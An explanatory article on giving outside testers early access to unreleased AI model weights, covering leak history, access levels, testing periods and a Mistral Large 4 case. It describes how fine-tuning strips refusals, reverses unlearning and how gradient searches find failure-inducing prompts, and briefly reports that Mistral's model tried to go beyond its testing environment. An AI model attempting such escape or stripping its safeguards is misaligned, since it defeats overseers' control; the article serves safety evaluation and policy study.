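# Sharing unreleased AI model weights with outside testers, and the record of leaks

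## What weights are, and what it means to share them before release

Sharing model weights before release means giving outsiders the files needed to run an AI model before its developer has published them, or when the developer doesn't plan to publish them. The outsiders may be safety testers, government institutes, academics, or companies that will run the model for customers on release day. They can find faults while the developer still has time to fix the model or drop it. They can also lose control of the files. The weights of Meta's language model LLaMA spread across the internet in March 2023, and the weights of a model by the French company Mistral spread under the name "miqu" in January 2024. A developer can reduce this risk by letting outsiders study the model on machines it controls.

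### Weights as files

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with a user's text to produce a reply. Training adjusts the weights gradually, using an enormous number of examples, until the output is close to what the developer wants. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out in a report on open models that adapting a finished model takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one. Anyone who has the weights therefore has the expensive part, and can run the model or change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of their own choosing.

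The size of a model's weight files is the number of parameters times the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4.5 bits | Time to copy the 16-bit files at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
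| 65 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 37 GB | 17 minutes |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 39 GB | 19 minutes |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 228 GB | 1.8 hours |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB (2 TB) | 1,000 GB | 563 GB | 4.4 hours |

The smaller columns come from quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits but loses some quality. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports in *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8* that going from 16 bits to 8 roughly halves the files. Going lower takes more care, since four bits can express only 16 different values. The uploader TheBloke describes a common solution in *Llama 2 70B*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The format divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block a scale and a starting point, each stored in 6 bits. Each weight then needs only 4 bits to mark its place within the block's range. Every eight blocks, or 256 weights, also share two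 16-bit numbers. The total for 256 weights is 1,152 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight: 1,024 for the weights, 96 for the scales and starting points, and 32 for the shared numbers.

For 70 billion parameters, the arithmetic gives about 39 GB. TheBloke's 4-bit files are 39.07 GB and 41.42 GB, depending on the variant, and the larger 5-bit file is 48.75 GB. TheBloke recommends the 41.42 GB version as balanced, rates the quality loss at 5 bits as very low, and warns of significant loss in a 2-bit file of 29.28 GB. These one-line labels come without test scores, so they are only a rough guide to quality. The miqu files that miqudev posted in *miqu-1-70b* were of this kind, at 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. The smallest file of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA in *llama 65b GGUF* is 27.04 GB.

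Storing a model is easier than running it. TheBloke's recommended file needs about 44 GB of memory, which a well-equipped desktop computer has. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at 11 of NVIDIA's H100 chips at 16 bits (about $300,000 before servers), or eight chips at 8 bits (about $200,000). Someone who has the weights can rent such machines by the hour, so the purchase price overstates the barrier. Still, fewer people can run a very large leaked model than a small one, even if the files spread just as widely.

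### What a developer can take back

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Outsiders can use a closed-weight model only through a service that the developer or its partners run. In a gated release, the developer or a hosting site distributes the weights only to people whose applications it has approved. Gating controls who gets the first copies but not what happens to them afterwards.

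When a developer runs a model as a service, users send requests to its machines and receive only the replies. The developer can block a user, replace the model for everyone or switch it off. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through ChatGPT, and restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that users download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but every existing copy would still work.

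Removing files from a website stops new downloads from that site, but people who already have copies can still pass them on. Mistral published its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, where people who download a file also send pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to switch off.

Open weights are also harder to repair. A host can correct a closed model for all its users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a fix and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), cannot guarantee that anyone adopts it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open releases "one-directional", meaning that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out.

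NTIA says, however, that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent takedown requests. It might therefore be difficult to offer a leaked trillion-parameter model openly as a service. But the files would still exist, and the developer can't send a request to someone who keeps their copy secret.

### White-box access without a copy

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classify outside examiners' access by how much of the model it opens up. With black-box access, testers can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets testers read and alter the internals: the weights, the activations (intermediate values computed on the way to an answer) and the gradients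 (how much a small change in any of these numbers would change the result).

Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, and the freedom to redefine the goal of that training as white-box access. The 2024 audit paper groups fine-tuning with the white-box methods. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, classify seeing the model's written reasoning as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box. Charnock and colleagues also count as black-box access the testing of a reduced-safeguard version, which refuses less and which developers give to testers to show what the model can do. Readers therefore can't tell from the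 term "grey-box access" alone exactly what a company let testers do.

Testers can have full white-box access to a model without having its files. In the audit paper, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any procedure they like on the model but, unlike testers with unrestricted access, cannot copy its parameters. Their comparison of access levels includes ten testing methods that work on the model itself, from ordinary test questions to fine-tuning and the study of internal mechanisms. Testers with de facto white-box access can use all ten.

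A plainer name for this is hosted white-box access. The tester works on machines that the developer or a trusted third party controls, and the files stay there. The tester may send programs to those machines over a network and receive the results, or may go to the developer's premises. In the other arrangement, the tester holds a copy of the files on its own machines, outside the developer's control. Both count as white-box access, but the files can leak from the tester's machines only if the tester holds a copy.

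The equivalence holds less well in practice than in theory. Some results would help a tester reconstruct the weights, and Casper and colleagues give the example of the product of the weights and the activations that feed into them. The host must therefore decide which results the tester may receive. In 2024, Casper and colleagues thought that building an interface that was comprehensive, flexible and secure all at once was an open research problem. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still expected that the tools for private access would need to become more efficient before companies could rely on them at scale.

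Having a copy of the weights also has advantages besides letting testers examine the model more deeply. Solaiman and colleagues note that people who run a model on their own hardware keep the same version and depend on nobody else for access. They can also keep sensitive data to themselves. This is valuable to testers who want to be independent, because the developer cannot change the model halfway through a study, watch the tests or cut them short. But this lack of control also means the developer has no remedy if the copy leaks.

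### Planned release and no planned release

How much a leak costs depends partly on what the developer meant to do with the weights.

Suppose a developer intends to publish a model's weights in six weeks, but they leak today. If nothing would have changed in those six weeks, the public gets the same files early, perhaps before the documentation and supporting software are ready, and the added harm is probably small. But the developer may have set that time aside to learn something. Casper and colleagues, in their survey of open-weight risks, describe staged deployment as a way to spot unexpected uses and revise the safeguards or the release plan before the weights go out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) makes the related point that every step before an open release matters more because the release cannot be undone.

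A leak takes that option away. If a tester reports in the third week that the model gives real help with building a weapon, the developer can cancel the official release, but people will still have the leaked copy. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the faulty version will still be in circulation.

If the developer never meant to publish the weights, a leak is an irreversible release of a model that nobody had prepared for release. Developers of closed models rely heavily on protections outside the weights, such as filters that screen requests and replies, and staff who close abusers' accounts. Someone with the files can run the model without any of these. Tse and colleagues argue that higher risk thresholds can be acceptable for closed models because restricted access removes some of the risk, provided that the safeguards work. A developer may have reasonably judged a model safe enough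 to offer as a service, but that doesn't mean the model is safe when anyone can download it.

The contrast can be overstated. As NTIA acknowledges, users already get round some safeguards on closed models with carefully worded prompts or by fine-tuning through the developer's own service. Open models may also soon offer the same abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, cites an estimate that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, a leak of a leading closed model would often give the public abilities it would have had within a year. That time could still matter a great deal if defenders needed it to prepare, and a benchmark average may hide a longer lead in a particular dangerous skill.

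Some cases fall between the two. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers but not to the public, so it had accepted that copies would exist outside the company. A developer may also plan to publish a model but give testers a version with reduced safeguards that it will never publish. People could fine-tune the ordinary model to refuse less once it is released, but a leak of the testers' version would save them that work.

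### Leaks, thefts and other breaches

A weight leak is the spread of weight files to people the developer had not authorised to have them. An intruder who copies the weights from the developer's servers commits theft, which Brundage and colleagues class as an information-security risk. Theft may not lead to wider spread, because a rival company or foreign state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself. If the thief posts the files, the theft becomes the source of a leak. With early access, the danger is that an authorised recipient passes the files on or stores them carelessly, which stronger defences around the developer's own servers do not prevent.

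A leak of documents about a model differs from a leak of its weights. Charnock and colleagues distinguish access to a model from information about it, such as its training data, internal test results and filter design. Leaked documents could help a competitor imitate the model or an attacker get past its safeguards, but nobody can run the model from them, and the developer can change a filter after its details become public.

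Someone who uses a hosted model without authorisation also does not get a copy of its weights. Programs connect to a hosted model with a key, which works as a password, and Solaiman and colleagues mention stolen keys as a weakness of such services. A thief can do harm for as long as the key works, but the developer can cancel it.

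## Who gets early access, and on what terms

Developers give outsiders early access to a model for different reasons, and the reason largely determines what they share. A tester checking whether a model helps with building a weapon can often do so by sending it questions over the internet, but a company that has to make the model run on its own hardware needs the weights. Developers often write only that somebody had "early access", without saying whether that person or organisation had a copy of the weights.

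### GPT-2 and its research partners

OpenAI set an early precedent in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared that people would use the model to produce misleading text in bulk, so in February it published only a version less than a tenth of the size. It released two larger versions over the next six months and the full model in November. Before then, it shared the full model's weights with research groups at Cornell University, the University of Oregon, the University of Texas at Austin and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. It also published the legal agreement it had drawn up for such sharing, so that other organisations could reuse it.

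The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing to see whether it would produce propaganda, and the Texas group studied how well software could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and the next size down, which was already public, scored 6.72. OpenAI gave this small difference as one reason for releasing the full model.

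None of the four academic groups that held GPT-2 before its full release is known to have leaked it. By the end, a leak would probably have done little harm, because two computer science graduates had published their own replica of the full model in August 2019. GPT-2 was a fairly easy case, because few groups held it, the model was small, and its developer was already moving towards publishing it.

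### Contracted safety testers

Specialist companies and non-profits now do much of the outside testing before release. Developers engage them to look for particular dangers, under contracts that are rarely public. The testers usually work with closed models through an API, which lets programs send requests to a model on the developer's machines. For example, Google gave outside groups black-box access to a checkpoint (a version saved at a particular point in training) of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", according to a quotation in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

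Developers' published accounts don't make clear whether outside testers get more generous terms for open-weight models, as one might expect given that the weights will soon be public anyway.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, had four organisations test its open-weight model Inkling before releasing it. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists what each one tested. Scale AI, a data company, tried to make the model break its developer's rules of conduct. Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, for instance in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI systems, looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was being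 tested.

The testers reported no ability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Those who assessed safeguards reported none meaningfully weaker than those of such models. Because the comparison is with models people can already download, Inkling could pass it and still be of some use to an attacker. Thinking Machines accepts that the comparison isn't sufficient by itself, and says it also considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation, or its ability to handle images and sound, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

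It is unclear whether the four testers held copies of the weights, because Thinking Machines says only that it gave them "early access to Inkling". FAR.AI's task of drawing out dangerous abilities might have involved fine-tuning, but testers also do such work with prompts alone. Even fine-tuning wouldn't prove that FAR.AI had the files, because Thinking Machines' Tinker service lets customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's machines.

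Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its refusals, so the most relevant version to test is one that no longer refuses. Thinking Machines made such versions and tested them for weapons knowledge and hacking ability. It found that they give an attacker no more help than existing open models do. It doesn't report that any of the four outside organisations repeated this experiment or examined the altered versions, so on the published account, the most important finding for an open release comes from the developer alone.

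### Reviewing the method or testing the model: gpt-oss

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of its open-weight model for the second time, saying the company needed to run more safety tests. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model on 5 August.

In the main part of the extra scrutiny, OpenAI's staff tried to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous. They trained it to comply with harmful requests, and then trained it further on biology or on hacking exercises. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a large computing budget. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), even these versions did not reach the level the company classes as "High" capability in biological and chemical weapons or in cyberattacks.

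Three outside reviewers examined the method used in this work: METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. OpenAI sent them an early draft of its paper and unpublished details of the training data and test set-up, and held a one-hour question-and-answer session with the paper's writers. The review did not require access to the model or its weights.

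OpenAI still acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on finding faults in laboratory procedures and wrote a new test on the same subject, with questions the model could not have seen in training. Reviewers who read a method can catch a weak experiment before anyone relies on it, but they have to take the developer's word for the results.

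SecureBio also tested the model in a separate role. It ran biology benchmarks and long design tasks, and had people try to extract harmful answers by hand. It found that an adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better than the ordinary version of DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison, but was less reliable and less thorough than OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI doesn't state whether SecureBio used an API or received the model files. It does state that it kept the adversarially trained versions internal rather than releasing them, but it could have done so while giving a single trusted tester either kind of access.

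SecureBio's comparison was soon out of date because two Chinese developers released the open-weight models Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 while the work was under way. OpenAI did its own comparison of these models with gpt-oss-120b and concluded that they had reached a competitive level in biology. It therefore relied on both outside testing and its own later tests to argue that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do.

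### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do much of the official testing. Developers have mostly given them access through voluntary agreements. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release. Governments can bring in specialists on weapons and cyberattacks, some of whom know things that a private tester could not legally learn.

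Published accounts of this work are vague about the form of access. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as miclchen quotes it, says the company gave UK AISI access to "an early snapshot" of the model. A snapshot is a saved version of the weights, but a developer can give testers access to one by running it on its own machines. That seems the more likely arrangement for a closed model, and the wording isn't evidence that the institute received the files.

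### Researchers who apply

Some developers invite applications from researchers they have no contract with. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models, with a deadline of 10 January 2025. *Early access for safety testing* asked for new tests of dangerous abilities and for controlled demonstrations of how a model could cause serious harm. It also said the programme would not replace formal safety testing or the company's work with the two government institutes.

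The call doesn't offer weights, and not all the tasks it suggests require them. A researcher can build and try a new test through an API. Demonstrating the worst a model can do is harder that way, because its refusals may hide an ability that fine-tuning would bring out.

A successful application for early access can give a tester either temporary permission to send requests to the model or a copy of its weights. Researchers who successfully applied to Meta for LLaMA in 2023 received the weights.

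### Launch partners

A launch partner gets a model early so that people can use it on release day. For gpt-oss, OpenAI named many launch partners, including Hugging Face, the cloud companies Microsoft and Amazon, the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD, and the makers of llama.cpp and vLLM, two free programs for running language models.

These partners have the strongest practical case for holding a copy, because a new model often has features that existing software can't yet handle. For example, the larger gpt-oss model divides each of its main layers into 128 sub-networks, called experts, and uses only four of them for each piece of text. It also stores most of its weights in a format that takes 4.25 bits per number. OpenAI designed its own layout for conversations too, and warns that the models won't perform at their best unless the software follows it correctly. Engineers can check that a program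 runs and fits in memory by using random numbers in place of the real weights, but to check that its answers are right, they need the real weights or at least a set of correct outputs to compare with.

The arrangement weakens security. The launch partners' engineers aren't looking for dangers, and each additional company adds people and machines that handle the files. Launch preparations can also reveal a model early, as when traces of gpt-oss appeared on Hugging Face a few days before its release. Developers seldom publish how long partners have the files or what the confidentiality agreements require. A developer could limit the exposure by sending the files late and to few partners, but the software might then not work with the model at release.

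### Customers who run models themselves

Some customers want to run a model on their own machines because they can't send their data elsewhere. KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs* cites banks, public administrations and industrial companies with confidential information as examples. If such a customer gets a model before release, or one that the developer never publishes, it holds a copy under a commercial contract.

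Before the gpt-oss launch, OpenAI worked with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake on uses that included running the models on the customer's premises and fine-tuning them on specialised data. Running a model that way requires having its weights, though OpenAI didn't say when each organisation received them.

A customer's access also lasts longer than a tester's. A safety tester's work has an end date, after which the developer can close the account or ask the tester to delete the files. A customer who builds a product on a model wants to keep it for years, and its staff may copy the files to several servers during ordinary work. The miqu files came from an early-access customer of this kind. Even if the customer is honest, a careless employee may leak the files.

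Defence has recently become another reason to give customers early access. Thinking Machines points to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let a small group of trusted organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair software weaknesses before the public could use the model. The idea comes from computer security, where people who discover a flaw commonly tell the software's maker before the public. Defenders can do this work through a hosted service, so a developer need not give them the weights.

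### How long testers get

Most published testing periods for recent models run from a few days to three weeks. miclchen collected the figures from developers' and testers' reports with an AI model's help and only spot-checked them, so individual entries could be wrong. Nearly all the figures are for closed models.

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's outside testers | About 2.5 months before release, inferred from the dates |
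| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing; access began four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
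| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attempts to defeat the safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for most kinds of evaluation. METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks, or about 15 working days. It received access on 10 July, four weeks before the release, but public information doesn't show whether it kept that access until release day. Most of the other periods in the table are much shorter. These figures may not be typical, though, since many developers report outside tests without giving their length, and testers can't always start useful work on the day they get access.

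A short testing period limits what a tester can investigate. Running an existing set of test questions may take an afternoon, but designing a new experiment after seeing something odd takes much longer. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, ahead of a release on 5 February. It decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

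Having the weights wouldn't necessarily make up for a short testing period. Fine-tuning a model and studying its internals take more preparation than sending it questions, so a tester with full access and one week might still do mostly black-box tests. It makes little sense for a developer to accept the risk of handing over a copy and then allow too little time to use it.

Developers also often keep training a model while outsiders test it. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and GPT-4o's outside testers saw several versions from different stages of training. Thinking Machines doesn't say which version of Inkling its four testers had. The version matters more with an open-weight release, because the last weeks of training may introduce a fault and the developer can't withdraw weights it has already released.

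### Mistral Large 4: tests in October, a different model at the end of the month

Mistral released Mistral Large 4, nicknamed "Le Chonk", in October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral promotes it mainly for programming and cyber defence.

On 6 October, Mistral opened a public preview through its API. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* describes two kinds of access. Ordinary users got a service that Mistral monitored and that automatically blocked malicious requests, particularly those about hacking. "Privileged" partners (leading cybersecurity companies and state authorities) were to use a second, private API to reach a version with reduced safeguards and test the model's hacking abilities more deeply before the weights were released. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* describes this version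 as more permissive, with extended cyber abilities, and includes developers among those who could try it.

According to Journal du Net, the plan let partners query the model through an API while Mistral kept the weights. Partners could see what the model would do without most of its refusals, and Mistral could cut off an account. This was the safer choice for Mistral, since the miqu leak had come from one of its customers. But API access would not by itself let partners study the model's internals, and it is unclear whether they could fine-tune it.

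The model warranted close examination. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Reuters that it had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected this and was able to prevent it, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. Mistral also reported that the model solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while leading closed models scored near zero. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* explains that the closed models refused parts of the task, so their scores are a poor measure of their skill.

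Mistral had told the press that it would publish the weights on 27 October, and published them on the 29th. There were 17 working days from 6 October to the day before release, slightly fewer than the European code's figure even if partners had access from the first morning. The partners were also working with a model that Mistral was still changing. Mistral wrote in its announcement of the preview, which ITPro quotes, that the training run behind it was "still in flight".

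The published model had three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and whatever led to success is strengthened. KultureGeek gives the published model a success rate of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of programming through typed commands, against 28% for the preview. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the extra training also raised the model's scores in cyber defence. Finding a flaw to fix it takes many of the same skills as finding one to exploit it, so the model probably improved in the area that the partners were there to examine.

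A dangerous ability that partners found in the preview was very likely still in the released files on 29 October, because further training of this sort tends to add skills. A finding that the preview could not do something is much weaker evidence about the released model, which had since become considerably better at related work. The permissive version makes the tests more relevant in one respect, since it is closer to what an attacker would have after fine-tuning away the refusals.

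Mistral has warned that the safeguards on its API don't automatically carry over to copies that people run themselves, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The same report says the model refused an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three public tests, the highest rate among open models by Mistral's figures. News.at notes that all the test values come from Mistral. A high refusal rate helps against casual misuse, but it doesn't protect against someone prepared to retrain the model.

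Outsiders influenced the final version. Mistral thanked its early-access customers and partners for their feedback, and CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that testing with governments and corporate users helped improve performance. But improving performance is not the same as checking safety, and CNA gives no indication that any outsider examined the final weights before they went online. Mistral acknowledged in its own risk assessment that the model could help some users carry out real cyberattacks.

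Mistral has still not publicly released its specialised variant for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Selected partners, including Orange Cyberdefense, have access to it. According to Arab48's *نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي أوروبي بتريليون معامل يدخل مرحلة الإتاحة المفتوحة* (2026), Mistral vets these partners, binds them by contract, and allows tests only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to examine. The published terms do not specify whether partners use the variant through an API or hold its files. If they hold the files, a leak would give the public a more capable attacking tool than the one Mistral chose to release.

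Mistral could have closed much of the gap between the tested and the released model by giving the partners a week or two with the final weights before publication. That would have meant releasing the model later, or stopping training sooner and publishing a weaker one.

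## What testers can find with access to the weights

White-box access lets testers train a model further, read its activations and search systematically for inputs that make it fail. Published experiments show that further training helps testers a great deal. Reading a model's internals has helped less, and in one large trial it did worse than well-designed questioning. Testers could do nearly all of this work on machines that the developer controls.

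### Fine-tuning, activations and gradients

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who asks about growing a pathogen and gets a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it but was trained not to reveal it. A tester with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and measure the underlying ability. In their 2024 paper on AI audits, Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful training examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

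Members of the public can also fine-tune an open-weight model to disable its safeguards. According to the 2026 survey by Casper and colleagues, people have already done this to thousands of open text models.

Activations can contain information that a model never puts into words. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that had information about a user's gender but refused to state it. The study found strong signals for "female" in the model's activations during the refusal. People who have the weights can both read and alter activations, so a stranger may be able to extract knowledge that never appears in an open-weight model's replies.

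Reading activations could also help to show that a model does not do something. The audit paper gives the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A tester who can only ask questions can only collect cases in which it didn't. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. But a classifier can also fail because it is poorly made, so the strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the tools.

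Gradients help testers search for inputs that cause failures by showing which small changes to an input would push the output towards a bad answer. This works very well on images, where a program can adjust every pixel slightly. Text is harder because a program has to swap whole words or word fragments, and the gradient only suggests which swaps to try. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them.

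Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run the same search. Users of a closed model can't do so directly, but they can try attacks found on open models. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open models. An open release can therefore also expose weaknesses in other companies' models, which a developer would miss if it tested only its own.

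### Are black-box tests enough?

The audit paper's main argument is that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of a language model's possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. If they find no failure, there may be none, or they may have guessed badly. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

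Casper and colleagues add that black-box testers can't examine the model separately from the filters around it. This is a serious problem for open-weight models, since users can run them without the filters. However, a developer can solve it by letting testers switch the filters off, and Charnock and colleagues still count that as black-box access.

Google took the opposite view in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was discussing code, not weights, but there are also reasonable arguments for black-box testing of models.

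Testing a model with questions alone takes less work than testing it with access to its internals. A tester can send an existing set of questions to a new model with little preparation, and the developer doesn't have to build a secure way to expose the internals. Charnock and colleagues warn that deeper access takes up the developer's staff time and gives a dishonest tester more opportunity to reconstruct parts of the model. Fine-tuning also needs carefully chosen software settings, which the audit paper says can take weeks or months to work out.

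Black-box results are also easier to compare. If two models answer the same questions under the same conditions, the difference in their scores probably reflects the models. If testers fine-tune the models first, the difference may instead reflect the training data, the settings or how hard the testers tried. According to the 2026 survey, tampering tests, in which testers alter a model's weights or activations, are highly sensitive to such choices, and no existing set of tests covers the full range of alterations. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common toolkit intended to reduce this problem. The toolkit applies standard attacks, then measures compliance with harmful requests and general ability.

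Finally, most people use a model without altering it. Testing a version with its refusals removed won't show whether the ordinary version flatters its users or gives poor medical advice, so black-box tests are still worth doing. But they aren't enough before an open release, because some users will alter the model.

### What tampering brings back

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches directly. The team applied eight "unlearning" methods to a small open-weight model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. These methods train a model to lose particular knowledge, in this case biology with dangerous uses, while keeping its other abilities. The team saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

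They then attacked every version in 11 ways. In five, they searched for wording that would bring the knowledge back, and in six, they altered the model's weights or activations. The table gives scores on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and the best version from four of the methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Before any attack | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack |
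|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The model still had nearly all of the knowledge after representation rerouting, but a tester who tried only inputs would have concluded that the method had removed it. Fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 training steps, a tiny fraction of the work needed to train a model. The last method in the table held up best, but it damaged the model so badly that the model often had difficulty writing fluently.

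Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could reveal a model's vulnerability to input attacks that testers hadn't thought of. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute contributed attacks that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the 65. Adding tampering results to a statistical model for predicting the worst input attack raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

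These figures are less impressive than they look because the versions were far from independent: all came from one small model, and 64 of them came from eight methods. In a separate test on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but the team found no clear correlation between the two, which they attribute to the small number of models.

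Tampering with a model's weights can also outperform input attacks without predicting how well those attacks work. For the rerouted model, tampering gave a score of 66%, while no prompt got above 28%. The 66% figure would be relevant if the developer were going to publish the weights, but if it were only going to offer the model as a service, that figure would greatly overstate what users could extract with the prompts tested.

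Two of the five input attacks also needed white-box access, because they used gradients to choose their wording. The best of the five added only two points to the rerouted model's score, so gradient searches revealed almost nothing about that model that fine-tuning didn't reveal far more easily. Tampering also used less compute than the leading input attacks, which weakens the cost argument for black-box testing once a tester has a working set-up.

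The team used a model that anyone could download, but none of the experiments required having a copy. A host could have let the team fine-tune the model, alter its activations and collect the scores. The institute's secret attacks may be an exception in practice, because a developer that runs a tester's programs may be able to see how they work. A tester that wants to reuse a secret method on the developer's next model has some reason to prefer running it on its own machines or a third party's.

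### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous before its release. Training the model not to refuse requests brought its refusal rate near zero but left its general science ability about the same. The team also trained it further in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing.

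In biology, fine-tuning made a large difference on some tests. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the version meant for release scored zero because it refused to answer, but the altered version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Much of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser better. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

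The comparison with OpenAI's closed model o3 was more reassuring. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four automated tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3, and it led DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing by roughly three to five points.

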